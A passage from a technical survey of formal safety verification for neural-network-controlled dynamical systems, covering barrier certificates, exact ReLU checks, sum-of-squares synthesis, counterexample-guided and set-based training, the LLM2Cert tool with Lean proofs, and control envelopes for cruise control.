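The drawback of this simplicity is the error ε. It applies throughout X, even where the polynomial is almost exact, so a poor fit in one region weakens the check everywhere. A better fit requires a higher degree, and the matrix in the optimisation problem grows quickly with both the degree and the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree 6, it has 10 rows with two variables and 455 with twelve. The verifier must also prove the bound ε. Comparing p with the network at sampled states does not prove it, so the approach still requires bound propagation or a Lipschitz constant. If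 the plant's dynamics include sines or exponentials, they need a separate approximation.

### Exact checks for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear on each of a finite number of pieces, and within a piece every neuron stays either on or off. A verifier can use this structure to check a certificate without approximation. A network with n neurons can have up to 2^n pieces, but the flow condition only has to be checked on the pieces that the certificate's zero level passes through.

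Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give a test that is both necessary and sufficient. Let wᵢ be the gradient of B on piece i. The sublevel set is forward invariant exactly when

wᵢ · f(x) ≤ 0

at every state x where the zero level meets piece i, for every piece that the zero level crosses or shares a whole face with. The theorem assumes that f is locally Lipschitz and that the zero level is exactly the boundary of the sublevel set, so B may not be 0 over a whole region.

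This result is useful because of kinks. An earlier exact test by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) used the Bouligand tangent cone, the one in Nagumo's condition, and had to check every combination of pieces that meet on the zero level separately. If n pieces meet at one state, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Ren and colleagues use Clarke's tangent cone instead, which gives the same answer for invariance but needs only one check per piece. For the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, the earlier test has to check all four edges and all four corners, while the newer test checks only the edges.

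The algorithm starts with one state where B is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the line between them to find a piece on the zero level. It then moves to neighbouring pieces across shared faces until it finds no new ones. If the zero level is connected, this reaches all of it. On each piece, the algorithm first runs an optimiser to look for a violation. If the optimiser finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists. When the system is linear, the check on each piece is a linear program, which can be solved exactly.

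Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates on four systems, proving 17 valid and 7 invalid. The earlier method proved five of them valid. On the others, it gave no answer or ran out of memory. The table shows some of the larger cases.

| System | State variables | Neurons in the hidden layers | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 64, 64 | valid | 216 s |
| Arch3 | 2 | 96, 96 | invalid | 774 s |
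| Complex | 3 | 96, 96 | valid | 19,686 s |
| Linear4d | 4 | 48 | valid | 9,993 s |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24, 24 | invalid | 22,571 s |
| Decay | 6 | 12, 12 | invalid | 31,113 s |

Checking time rises sharply with dimension. Checking a network with 128 neurons took less than four minutes in two dimensions, while checking one with 24 neurons took more than eight hours in six. The check is still necessary, because training meant to produce valid certificates also produced the seven invalid ones.

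The network in these experiments is the certificate, and the systems have no neural controller. The theorem allows one, because a closed loop with a ReLU or tanh controller is locally Lipschitz if the plant is. With a ReLU controller, the verifier could divide each piece of B into smaller parts on which the controller is linear too. For a linear plant, every check would still be a linear program, but there would be many more checks.

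### Systems that preserve order

The methods so far need a lot of computation for systems with more than a handful of state variables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certifies systems with thousands of variables, but only if they are monotone. A discrete-time system is monotone if raising any coordinate of the state or input never lowers any coordinate of the next state. In a simple traffic model, for example, adding cars to one stretch of road never reduces the number of cars on any stretch at the next step. The method also requires that an unsafe state stay unsafe when any of its coordinates increases, which holds if "unsafe" means that some density is too high.

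For such systems, Alavi and colleagues prove that safety is equivalent to the existence of a certificate B that never decreases when a coordinate increases. Checking a whole box of states then requires only its lowest corner a and highest corner b. If B(a) ≤ 0, then B must also be at most 0 at the successor of b. This is enough because, for any x in the box with B(x) ≤ 0, a is below x, so B(a) ≤ 0 and the condition applies. The successor of x is below the successor of b, so B is also at most 0 at the successor of x.

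The running example with a 0.1 hold is monotone because the next reading, 1.105x − 0.316 tanh(x), increases with x. Suppose the state starts between 0 and 1 and must stay below 2, and let B(x) = x − 1.45. Two boxes cover the safe states. In the box from 0 to 1.5, the highest state moves to 1.372, where B is negative. In the box from 1.5 to 2, B is positive at the lowest state, so that box needs no check. Evaluating the controller once, at x = 1.5, proves that every reading is safe.

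The method needs only a simulator that computes the next state, not the plant's equations. It also uses a form of k-induction, which lets it work with fewer and larger boxes. Alavi and colleagues used a neural certificate to certify a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and a disturbance as its varying input. This took 542 seconds and about 151,000 simulator queries. They also trained a neural certificate and a neural controller together for a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators with the layout of a European power grid model, which took 787 seconds and 13,666 queries. Fossil 2.0, a tool that combines neural certificates with SMT solving, did not finish any of the large cases within 12 hours, and a method based on Lipschitz constants ran out of memory.

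These figures are weak evidence about neural controllers in general. In a monotone system, the lowest allowed input always leads to the lowest next state. If any controller keeps such a system safe, then so does one that always applies the lowest input, so finding a safe controller for the oscillators is much easier than one would expect from the number of states. The method also requires that the trained controller's output never fall as the state rises. This rules out controllers that push back harder as the state grows, like the one in the running example, because their output falls.

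The number of boxes can still be a problem. On a traffic model with only two state variables and ordinary one-step induction, four boxes were not enough, and the refinement procedure needed 103,000. The proof also depends on the system being monotone. Alavi and colleagues rely on knowledge of the system for monotonicity, since simulator queries alone cannot establish it.

### When a computed check is a proof

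All of these methods run on computers that round numbers, and a small rounding error can make a false inequality appear true. Bound propagation can allow for this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With ordinary rounding, the bounds may be slightly wrong, and a theorem that assumes exact arithmetic no longer applies to the result.

Sum-of-squares programming is more vulnerable to numerical error, because a convex solver stops when its equations hold approximately, so the squares it returns do not add up exactly to the polynomial. This matters most when the polynomial has no margin above zero. For example, x² − 2x + 1 equals (x − 1)², so it is never negative. If rounding changes the last coefficient to 0.9999999, the polynomial is negative at x = 1, yet a solver with a tolerance of one in a million would accept both versions.

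If there is some slack, the verifier can often repair the solver's result. It rounds the numbers to nearby fractions, adjusts them so that the identity holds exactly, and uses exact arithmetic to confirm that the remaining terms are still sums of squares. Suppose the solver returned 0.4999999 instead of 0.5 as the factor of B in the identity for the running example. Rounding it to 1/2 restores the identity. Even without rounding, the constant 0.7529 would easily cover the error for |x| ≤ 2. A polynomial that touches 0 has no such slack, so the repair can fail.

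Cao and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice by rechecking certificates from five existing tools under exact conditions. Certificates for 19 systems had passed the tools' own checks, but only 11 systems still had one after the recheck. For four certificates, the recheck returned only δ-sat. Another four, which were Lyapunov functions from SynNLF, a tool that relies on a floating-point sum-of-squares solver, failed the stricter check. Some of these eight may still be valid, since δ-sat and inconclusive numerical results leave the question open. All four certificates from the bound propagation method of Vertovec and colleagues passed, but the recheck also used bound propagation.

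Accepting an SMT solver's unsat result usually requires trusting the whole solver. A proof assistant offers a higher standard because a small core of the program, called the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from fixed logical rules. In the proof assistant Lean, a mistake in the software that finds a proof cannot make a false theorem pass, as long as the kernel is correct. The theorem must still describe the right system, which the kernel cannot check.

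### LLM2Cert and its benchmark

LLM2Cert, built by Cao and colleagues, combines SMT solvers with Lean. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol proposes a formula for the certificate and, if the plant has a free input, another for the controller. The system then lists the conditions that the certificate must satisfy and sends each one to SMT solvers or to Lean. If the solvers return δ-sat or run out of time, the system sends the condition to Lean. The language model writes the Lean proof and uses Lean's error messages to correct it. It may not change the statement it has to prove, and the system rejects proofs that contain gaps or additional axioms.

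In one of the benchmark's safety problems, the system has two state variables and starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe set is a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). With the sign convention used here, the model proposed B(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1 and a controller with the inputs −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and −x₂/(1 + x₂²). SMT solvers quickly proved the sign conditions and the limits on the inputs. The flow condition contains a cosine, and dReal can't check it because the region is unbounded. cvc5, the only solver that could accept the formula, timed out after 30 seconds.

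The language model proved this condition in Lean at the third attempt. The Lie derivative of B is minus the sum of these terms:

- 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²)
- (x₁²/5 − 7/5) x₁x₂
- (2/5)(1 + cos x₁) x₂²

On the zero level, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so neither square exceeds 1. Both denominators in the first line are therefore at most 2, and the line is at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. In the second line, the absolute value of the bracket is at most 7/5 and that of x₁x₂ is at most 1/2, so the line is at least −7/10. The third line is never negative. The sum is therefore at least 3/10, and the Lie derivative is at most −3/10.

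The benchmark, DynaCertBench, has 105 instances. Cao and colleagues selected 80 from the literature after removing duplicates and near-duplicates from 233 candidates. They extended 11 existing systems and constructed another 14 with five to ten state variables. Each run could last up to 40 minutes and try up to five certificates.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 instances (77%): 66 of the 80 from the literature, 7 of the 11 extended ones and 8 of the 14 new ones. It verified 45 of the 54 safety problems, which make up about half of the benchmark. The other problems concern stability, regions of attraction (sets of starting states that all converge to the equilibrium) and forward invariant sets. LLM2Cert verified 57 instances when Cao and colleagues allowed only SMT solvers, and 60 when they allowed only Lean.

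To compare the checking methods, they then tried to prove each of the 81 successful certificates again, using SMT solvers alone and Lean alone. The solvers proved 59. The 22 they could not resolve, even with 15 minutes for each condition, all belong to systems with non-polynomial terms. Lean proved 64. The solvers were much faster where they worked, averaging 3.7 seconds per certificate against almost 10 minutes for Lean. In the full system, SMT solvers proved 253 of the 296 individual conditions and Lean proved the other 43, so most of the results still depend on trusting the solvers.

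In six of the 24 failures, the language model produced no usable certificate in time. The other 18 reached Lean, but the proof was left incomplete, most often because time ran out. Other tools solved two of these 24 cases.

Only one of the 91 benchmark instances that come from the literature or extend it has a fixed neural network controller. It is a pendulum controlled by a single tanh neuron, u = 20 tanh(−23.29θ − 5.27ω), where θ is the angle and ω its rate of change. The task is to verify a region of attraction rather than prove that the system avoids an unsafe set. Another system originally had a tanh controller, but the origin was not an equilibrium under it, so Cao and colleagues let the language model choose a new controller.

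A proof like the one above works because the formulas are short enough to manipulate by hand. With a controller of several hundred neurons, the Lie derivative would contain thousands of weights, and a Lean proof would need a systematic way to bound the network. Cao and colleagues cite *TorchLean* (2026) as a step toward this. It defines neural networks inside Lean, so the kernel can check bounds on what a learned controller does.

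## Finding a certificate

A verifier can only check an existing candidate certificate. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) calls constructing the certificate the "practical crux" of the approach.

The search is hard partly because a single state that violates the conditions on B invalidates the proof. It also requires choosing a template for B in advance. A template that is too simple contains no certificate, as with ax + b in the running example, while a richer one has more coefficients to find and gives the verifier a harder formula to check. There is no general way to tell beforehand which template is enough.

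### Polynomials with unknown coefficients

Sum-of-squares programming can find B as well as check it. To find B in the running example, we again replace the controller with −1.75x + w, where |w| ≤ 0.61, so the closed loop is ẋ = −0.75x + w for |x| ≤ 2. We let B(x) = ax² + b, with a and b unknown, and use the exponential flow condition with λ = −0.5.

The condition on the initial set requires −B(x) to be non-negative wherever 1 − x² is. To express "wherever", the solver looks for a multiplier s ≥ 0 such that −B(x) − s(1 − x²) is a sum of squares. On the initial set, −B(x) is then a sum of two non-negative terms. The unsafe set and the bound on w get multipliers in the same way, using x² − 4 and 0.61² − w². If all three multipliers equal a, the expressions for the initial set, the unsafe set and the flow condition simplify to

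−a − b

4a + b

a(x − w)² − 0.5b − 0.3721a

The second must be positive, and the other two must be sums of squares. With a = 1, these conditions hold whenever −4 < b ≤ −1. Choosing b = −2.25 gives the familiar certificate x² − 2.25.

A solver finds such values by writing each polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials and Q is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q has no negative eigenvalues. For the third expression, z = (1, x, w) and Q has the rows

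(−0.5b − 0.3721a, 0, 0)

(0, a, −a)

(0, −a, a)

The entries are linear in a and b, so finding a and b is a convex problem, called a semidefinite programme. On larger problems the multipliers are polynomials too, and the solver finds their coefficients at the same time. It can't also find λ, because λB would then be a product of two unknowns. Imposing the condition only where B = 0 causes the same difficulty, because B then has an unknown multiplier.

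For a polynomial of degree 2k in n variables, the matrix Q needs a row for every monomial of degree at most k, or (n + k)! / (n! k!) rows in total.

| Variables | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 7 | 28 | 84 | 210 |
| 12 | 13 | 91 | 455 | 1,820 |

The Lie derivative has a higher degree than B, so its degree is usually the one that matters. If B has degree 4 and the polynomial that replaces the controller has degree 5, the Lie derivative can have degree 8. With 12 variables, Q then has about 1.7 million distinct entries.

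In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) timed the sum-of-squares tool PRoTECT on a family of linear systems. It took 0.8 seconds with four state variables, 7.7 seconds with six and 67.8 seconds with eight, so each extra pair of variables multiplied the time by about nine.

A solver's answer may also be hard to confirm. In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) used a sum-of-squares tool to look for polynomials of degree up to 4 on eight systems, and it produced five candidates. The SMT solver Z3 proved one valid, found a counterexample to another, and timed out on the other three. They attribute the timeouts to coefficients that differ greatly in size and have many decimal places.

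### Candidates from simulated trajectories

One can instead search for a certificate that meets the conditions at a finite number of states, then use a verifier to check the rest. Tuncali and colleagues did this in 2018, in an early demonstration that barrier certificates can work for systems with neural controllers.

Their certificate has the form B(x) = W(x) − ℓ, where ℓ is a constant level and W is a polynomial with unknown coefficients. W must be positive and decrease along trajectories. At a fixed state, the controller's output is just a number, so both requirements are linear in the coefficients even if the controller is a large network. In the running example with W(x) = ax², x changes at a rate of −1.215 when x = 1.5, so W decreases there if −3.65a < 0.

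The procedure has these steps:

1. Simulate the closed loop from random starting states.
2. Solve a linear programme for coefficients that make W positive and decreasing along the simulated trajectories.
3. Use dReal to search for a state outside both X₀ and Xᵤ where the Lie derivative of W is at least −10⁻⁶.
4. If dReal returns such a state, simulate from it, add the new constraints and go back to step 2.
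5. Otherwise, choose ℓ so that the set where W ≤ ℓ contains X₀ and no unsafe state.
6. Confirm both properties of this set with dReal. If either fails, try another level by binary search.

Leaving out X₀ in step 3 avoids the equilibrium, where the Lie derivative is 0 and the check would fail. This doesn't weaken the proof, because the barrier lies between X₀ and Xᵤ.

In the experiment, W is quadratic, so the barrier is an ellipse. The ellipse contains the rectangle X₀ if it contains the four corners. The unsafe set consists of half-planes, and the ellipse must not touch any of them. These requirements give a range for ℓ. The procedure ends without a conclusion if the linear programme has no solution or the search for W or ℓ reaches its limit on attempts.

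Simulation errors can produce a bad candidate W but not a false proof, since the method uses the simulations only to pick the candidate. The proof applies to the formulas and weights given to dReal, and Tuncali and colleagues assume the deployed controller uses the same ones.

Their plant is a Dubins car, which drives at constant speed V and can only steer. Its state consists of its distance d from a straight path and the angle θ between its heading and the path:

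ḋ = V sin θ

θ̇ = −u

The car starts with d between −1 and 1 and θ within π/16 (about 11 degrees) of zero. A state is unsafe if the distance exceeds 5 or the angle exceeds a limit just below 90 degrees. The controller has one hidden layer of tanh neurons. An evolutionary algorithm trained it to follow a path with bends, but the proof covers only straight paths.

Tuncali and colleagues tested 12 network sizes from 10 to 1,000 neurons. For each size they ran the procedure 30 times with different initial simulations. The table gives mean times for some of the sizes.

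| Neurons | One dReal query in step 3 | Whole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 s | 55 s |
| 20 | 2.6 s | 32 s |
| 100 | 4.1 s | 35 s |
| 300 | 380 s | 746 s |
| 500 | 379 s | 643 s |
| 700 | 19 s | 76 s |
| 1,000 | 50 s | 153 s |

The mean total time ranged from 32 to 746 seconds and did not rise steadily with network size. Tuncali and colleagues attribute the slow cases to the heuristics that dReal uses to split and discard boxes. The search for W took between one and three rounds on average.

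Proving safety for a controller with a thousand neurons in under three minutes was a strong result for 2018. But dReal only had to split a two-dimensional region, and an ellipse was enough to separate the initial set from the unsafe set. The experiment is so far weak evidence about plants with more state variables or unsafe sets that are harder to separate from the initial set.

### Training a network as the certificate

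A neural barrier certificate can have a zero level of almost any shape. Its output is not linear in its weights, however, so a linear programme can no longer find them. The usual method is gradient descent on a loss function that adds a penalty for each violated condition. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* uses a loss with three sums:

L = c₁ Σ max(0, B(x) + ε₁) over sampled initial states

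+ c₂ Σ max(0, ε₂ − B(x)) over sampled unsafe states

+ c₃ Σ max(0, ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) + ε₃) over other samples with |B(x)| ≤ ε₄

The constants c₁ to c₃ set how much each condition counts in the loss, and ε₁ to ε₃ are safety margins. For example, B(x) = x² − 0.64 is 0.36 at the initial state x = 1, so with no margin this state adds 0.36c₁ to the loss. Gradient descent then changes the weights to lower B there.

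The third sum uses a narrow band around the zero level because a random sample almost never has B exactly equal to 0. Peruffo and colleagues found that training sometimes produced a B with no samples in the band, which makes the third sum zero without correcting B. They replaced the penalty with a small, capped reward for each sample in the band where B decreases, so emptying the band no longer lowers the loss.

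They also added a small reward to the other two sums for exceeding the required margin, which gives B more slack. A plain penalty drops to zero once a sample has the correct sign with that margin, so training tends to leave B only just valid at the samples, and the verifier easily finds violations between them.

A large margin on the Lie derivative may not be enough for the verifier if the state moves fast and almost parallel to the barrier. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) and the velocity is (−1, 100), so the Lie derivative is −1. If the verifier can only show that the second component of the gradient is at most 0.02, its upper bound on the Lie derivative is −1 + 0.02 × 100 = +1. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* therefore adds a fourth penalty, on the Lie derivative divided by the product of the lengths of the gradient and the velocity. This quotient is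 the cosine of the angle between them, so the penalty favours trajectories that cross the barrier at a steeper angle.

### Learning from counterexamples

A loss of zero on samples is not a proof, so counterexample-guided synthesis alternates between training and verification. In the version by Peruffo and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Draw 500 or 1,000 random states.
2. Train B on them.
3. Ask an SMT solver for a state that violates a sign condition. If there is none, ask for one that violates the flow condition, which usually takes longer.
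4. If the solver proves that no violation exists, stop. B is a certificate.
5. Otherwise, generate a cloud of states around the counterexample and move each one in the direction that makes the violation worse. Add them to the samples and return to step 2.

The cloud is useful because a single new sample has little influence on training, and generating many counterexamples with the solver takes too long. Some solvers return states that only nearly violate a condition. These states are harmless as training samples, because the loop succeeds only when the solver proves that no violation exists.

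Peruffo and colleagues found certificates for all eight of their systems, which had up to eight state variables. No system needed more than eight rounds in the main experiment. They also reran an earlier method that trains on a dense grid and gets no feedback from the verifier. On a three-dimensional model of an aircraft avoiding an obstacle, the earlier method trained for 53 minutes on 2.1 million samples, while theirs needed 20 seconds and 500 samples.

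Gradient descent doesn't need a convex problem, so the loop can use the weaker flow condition on the zero level. That may explain why Peruffo and colleagues succeeded on a system called Darboux, where earlier convex methods had failed even with polynomials of degree 6. Their network uses powers as activation functions, so it is a polynomial, and its degree is only 3.

These results establish only a limited amount about neural controllers, because none of the eight systems has a neural controller and the flow condition allows a Lie derivative of 0 on the zero level, which leaves the gap shown in the x³ example.

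### When the loop must end

Peruffo and colleagues point out that their loop may never end, since there are infinitely many states from which to draw counterexamples. This can happen even when many valid certificates exist. Suppose the template for the running example is B(x) = x² − c, which is valid whenever 1 ≤ c < 4, and the learner always picks the smallest c that fits its samples. It starts with a sample at 0.5 and picks c = 0.25. The verifier returns 0.75 as a counterexample, so the learner picks c = 0.5625. If each new counterexample is halfway between the last one and 1, c approaches 1 but never reaches it.

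A better learner picks the middle of the remaining possible range. If c can be anything from 0 to 16, the first choice is 8. The verifier returns the unsafe state x = 2, where B is −4. A valid c must make 4 − c positive, which rules out 4 and above. The next choice is 2, which is valid. Each failure removes at least half the range and never removes a valid value. Because the valid values span a length of 3, at most two choices can fail, whichever counterexamples the verifier returns.

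Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024), in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, extend this idea to the last layer of a network. They first train the whole network, then freeze its hidden layers. The hidden layers turn each state into a list of M features φ(x), and the last layer combines these linearly:

B(x) = Cφ(x) + b

For a fixed state and a fixed λ, the step and sign conditions are linear in C and b. Each counterexample therefore cuts the space of possible last layers along a flat surface, with all valid choices on one side. The learner picks the analytic centre of the remaining region, a point near its middle, so that the next cut removes a large part of the region.

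Chen and colleagues prove that this search ends if the set of valid last layers contains a ball of some radius ε > 0. The number of rounds is at most of the order of

(m(M + 1))² / ε²

where m is the number of outputs of B. The guarantee depends on the frozen hidden layers. If no last layer works with them, the whole network needs retraining, and nothing guarantees that repeated retraining will succeed. The bound also counts rounds, not time, and each round needs a complete answer from the verifier.

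Chen and colleagues use a vector of functions B in place of a single function. Every component of B must be at most 0 on the initial set, and the first must be positive on the unsafe set. The step condition becomes B(x⁺) ≤ AB(x), where A is a matrix with no negative entries. If every component of B(x) is at most 0, then so is every component of AB(x), and the usual induction works.

This allows simpler functions. Suppose a position p increases by a constant velocity v at each step. The functions B₁ = p − a and B₂ = v satisfy the condition, because the next B₁ is B₁ + B₂ and B₂ does not change. Together they prove that an object that starts at or below a and isn't moving upwards never rises above a. Chen and colleagues give a case of this system that two linear functions can certify but one cannot. They also train A along with the network, which removes the need to guess λ in advance.

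The experiments cover two discrete-time systems with ReLU controllers. One is a double integrator (an object with a position and a velocity) whose controller has 15 hidden neurons. The other is a simplified quadrotor with six state variables, whose controller has 96 hidden neurons. Each setting was run eight times, with a limit of two hours. Of the two verifiers, one uses mixed-integer programming, which represents each ReLU neuron's on or off state as a whole-number variable. The other, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with splitting.

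| System | Verifier | Successes with fine-tuning | Successes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Mixed-integer | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Double integrator | α,β-CROWN | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Quadrotor | Mixed-integer | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Quadrotor | α,β-CROWN | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Fine-tuning helped in three of the four settings, though eight runs is a small sample. Some runs still failed, because even a finite number of rounds can take longer than two hours and the frozen layers may not allow any certificate. The proofs cover trajectories only while they stay in a chosen region. For the quadrotor, this region is a box one unit wide in each position coordinate, and its edge does not count as unsafe.

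### Training the controller as well

The methods so far keep the controller's weights fixed, and failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Training the controller and the certificate together lets the search change the controller to one whose safety is easier to prove.

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Hengjun Zhao and colleagues trained a controller and certificate together on almost the same car problem as Tuncali and colleagues. The controller had five ReLU neurons and the certificate had ten smooth ones. Both networks appear in the third sum of the loss, so each gradient step updates both. The samples came from a grid of 65,536 states and required no simulation. The first pair, trained with ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set to zero, failed the SMT check. After further training with ε₃ = 0.01, the pair passed, which proved the car safe.

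The resulting controller kept the car within the limits but steered badly. In a simulation that started one unit from the path, the car still had a large distance error after 60 time units. The loss contained no reward for following the path, so training did not optimize for it.

The running example shows how little a certificate constrains performance. With the controller u = −3 tanh(x) + 1 instead, the velocity is −0.215 at x = 1.5 and 2.215 at x = −1.5. Both still point inwards, so x² − 2.25 is still a certificate. But the state now settles at about 0.59 instead of 0, so the controller is provably safe but fails if its job is to hold the state at 0.

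Zhao and colleagues improved the car's steering by changing the loss. Raising ε₂, the margin on the unsafe set, to 0.8 moved the barrier inwards and reduced the distance error, which still settled above 0.5. They then added loss terms that push the state's velocity towards zero at the target and away from zero elsewhere. This brought the car close to the path, with performance comparable to a standard linear controller's. The SMT solver checked only safety, so the evidence for good steering comes from simulations.

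Another approach starts with a controller that already performs well. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) train one by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights to increase a numerical reward for good behaviour. They then enclose the network in a polynomial with an error bound and search for a neural barrier certificate using sum-of-squares methods. If the candidate is invalid, they turn it into a penalty in the reward and continue training the controller, repeating the cycle until they find a valid certificate. Their tool, NBCRL, handled nonlinear systems with up to 12 state variables.

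Keeping the original reward means training still rewards performance, which the 2020 loss did not do at first. But the penalty competes with that reward, and it depends on what the method can prove. A safe manoeuvre that is hard to certify can therefore be penalised as much as a dangerous one, which may make the controller more cautious than safety requires.

Joint training is therefore a way to design a controller that does the job and has a proof. It doesn't show whether an existing controller is safe. If engineers change the weights of a network they have already tested extensively, they have to repeat the tests. Abate contrasts joint training with control barrier functions, which leave the choice of input until after the search.

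### Moving the check into training

The counterexample loop trains on individual states and verifies whole regions in a separate step. In set-based training, the loss is computed over whole regions, so a loss of zero proves the certificate valid. Kranzlmüller and colleagues published a version for barrier certificates in May 2026.

The penalty for the initial set is the amount by which an upper bound on B exceeds 0. Passing a zonotope that contains all of X₀ through the network gives this bound. In the running example with B(x) = x² − c, the largest value on the initial set is 1 − c, so the penalty is max(0, 1 − c), which is zero exactly when B ≤ 0 on the whole set. A loss computed from samples at 0 and 0.5 would already be zero at c = 0.25. The penalty for the unsafe set uses a lower bound in the same way.

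The flow condition takes more work because the zero level moves whenever the weights change. At every training step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Split the state space into pieces, bound B on each piece, and discard pieces on which B cannot be 0.
2. On each remaining piece, enclose the gradient of B by working backwards through the layers.
3. Enclose the velocity of the state on the same piece.
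4. Multiply the two enclosures to get an upper bound on the Lie derivative.
5. Add a penalty if this bound is not below zero by a small margin.

Gradient descent can lower this loss by bringing B closer to being valid or by making it easier to bound. This reduces the risk of training a valid certificate that the verifier can't confirm. However, if the bounds are loose, the loss can penalise a B that is already valid. As with bound propagation, the proof is rigorous only if the computed bounds account for rounding.

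Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, training on each from ten random initialisations. Every run produced a certificate. The table compares mean times on seven of the benchmarks with those of PRoTECT and of Fossil, which uses the counterexample loop. Percentages are Fossil's success rates on benchmarks where some of its runs failed.

| Benchmark | State variables | Set-based training | Fossil | PRoTECT |
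|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | no certificate |
| Darboux | 2 | 5.2 s | 5.7 s (90%) | no certificate |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 16.9 s |
| Peruffo 4D | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Peruffo 6D | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (70%) | 7.7 s |
| Peruffo 8D | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80%) | 67.8 s |
| Ratschan 9D | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | no certificate |

Set-based training was faster than Fossil on nine of the 13 benchmarks, even though Fossil ran on a more powerful laptop. Fossil was faster on the other four, by a factor of nearly 200 on the exponential system. PRoTECT works only with polynomial systems, so it can't handle the exponential and Ratschan cases.

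For every benchmark with four or more state variables, the network representing B is a single linear layer. B is therefore linear and its zero level set is flat, so the search has only a handful of coefficients to find. Peruffo and colleagues also used linear functions for their systems with four, six and eight variables. These results show that the tools can handle many variables when a flat barrier is enough, but not how well they would work when a curved one is needed.

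The Ratschan benchmarks are also a weak test of infinite-horizon safety. In all four, the first coordinate rises at a rate close to 1, and the region under study is only 0.6 wide in that direction. Every trajectory therefore leaves the region in less than 0.65 time units, and the certificate does not cover what happens afterwards.

The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network and splitting scheme for each benchmark. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues varied these choices, a single linear layer always worked on the four-dimensional linear system, while a network with two hidden layers worked in 30% to 50% of runs. On the exponential system, the linear layer never worked, and the larger network worked in up to 90% of runs. Someone with a new system would have to find the right combination by trial and error.

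None of the 13 benchmarks has a neural controller. The method needs only an enclosure of the state's velocity on each piece, so it could handle a neural controller by passing the same zonotopes through the network. However, it would probably need many more pieces to bring the loss to zero.

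## Proving a safe region first and checking the network against it

The methods in the previous section search for a certificate for one network. Engineers can instead choose a region and a rule for which inputs a controller may apply at each state, and prove that any controller that obeys the rule keeps the system inside the region. They then check that the network obeys the rule everywhere in the region.

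### A rule for any controller

In the running example, suppose the controller holds its input u for 0.1 time units, so that the state moves from x to 1.105x + 0.105u. Let the region be |x| ≤ 1.5. The next reading stays in the region exactly when

−1.5 ≤ 1.105x + 0.105u ≤ 1.5

This inequality is the rule. It allows inputs between about −14.3 and 14.3 at x = 0, and between about −30 and −1.5 at x = 1.5.

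The safety proof does not involve a network. By induction, if the state starts in the region and every input obeys the rule, every reading is in the region. The motion between readings is safe too, because the state stays between two safe readings.

It remains to check that u = π(x) obeys the rule for every |x| ≤ 1.5. This check is open-loop: it concerns a single evaluation of the network and doesn't involve time or trajectories. The controller −3 tanh(x) comes closest to breaking the rule at the ends of the region. At x = 1.5 it outputs −2.715, well below the limit of −1.5.

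The region is the sublevel set B(x) ≤ 0, where B(x) = x² − 2.25, so its boundary is a barrier. The rule requires that if B is at most 0 now, it is also at most 0 at the next reading. This is the weakest form of the step condition, and it leaves the control input unspecified until the network is checked, when the network's output is used as the input.

The proof also covers networks that nobody has trained yet. The off-centre controller from the previous section, −3 tanh(x) + 1, outputs −1.715 at x = 1.5 and 3.715 at x = −1.5. It obeys the rule throughout the region, so it is safe, and no new proof about the plant is needed. Any network whose output stays within 1.2 of −3 tanh(x) also obeys the rule.

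*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a rule of this last kind. Its reference is a predictive controller that plans ahead at every step and is designed to tolerate a bounded error in its input. A network that imitates the controller within that bound has the same invariant region.

### Cruise control in differential dynamic logic

VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, takes its rule from a proof in differential dynamic logic. This is a formal language for systems that combine control decisions with differential equations. A typical safety claim has the form

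start → [(control; plant)*] safe

The square brackets mean "after every possible run". The star means any number of control cycles, so the claim covers all future time. The control part is a control envelope, a program that may pick any action the rule allows. To prove the claim, an expert supplies an invariant that holds at the start, still holds after one cycle under every allowed action, and implies safety. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the proof.

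In the cruise control example, p is the gap to the car in front, v is the rate at which the gap changes, and a is the rate at which v changes. Braking makes a positive, up to 100 in the example's units. The invariant is

p > 0 and v² ≤ 200p

This is the curved set from the NNV experiment. Under full braking, a car closing in loses v²/200 of its gap before it stops getting closer. The curved boundary is where the function v²/200 − p equals zero. This function is positive at every collision except when the cars touch at equal speeds, a case that the condition p > 0 excludes.

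The rule always allows full braking. Any other action must leave the state inside the curve after a full control cycle of 0.1 time units:

p + 0.1v + 0.005a > (v + 0.1a)²/200

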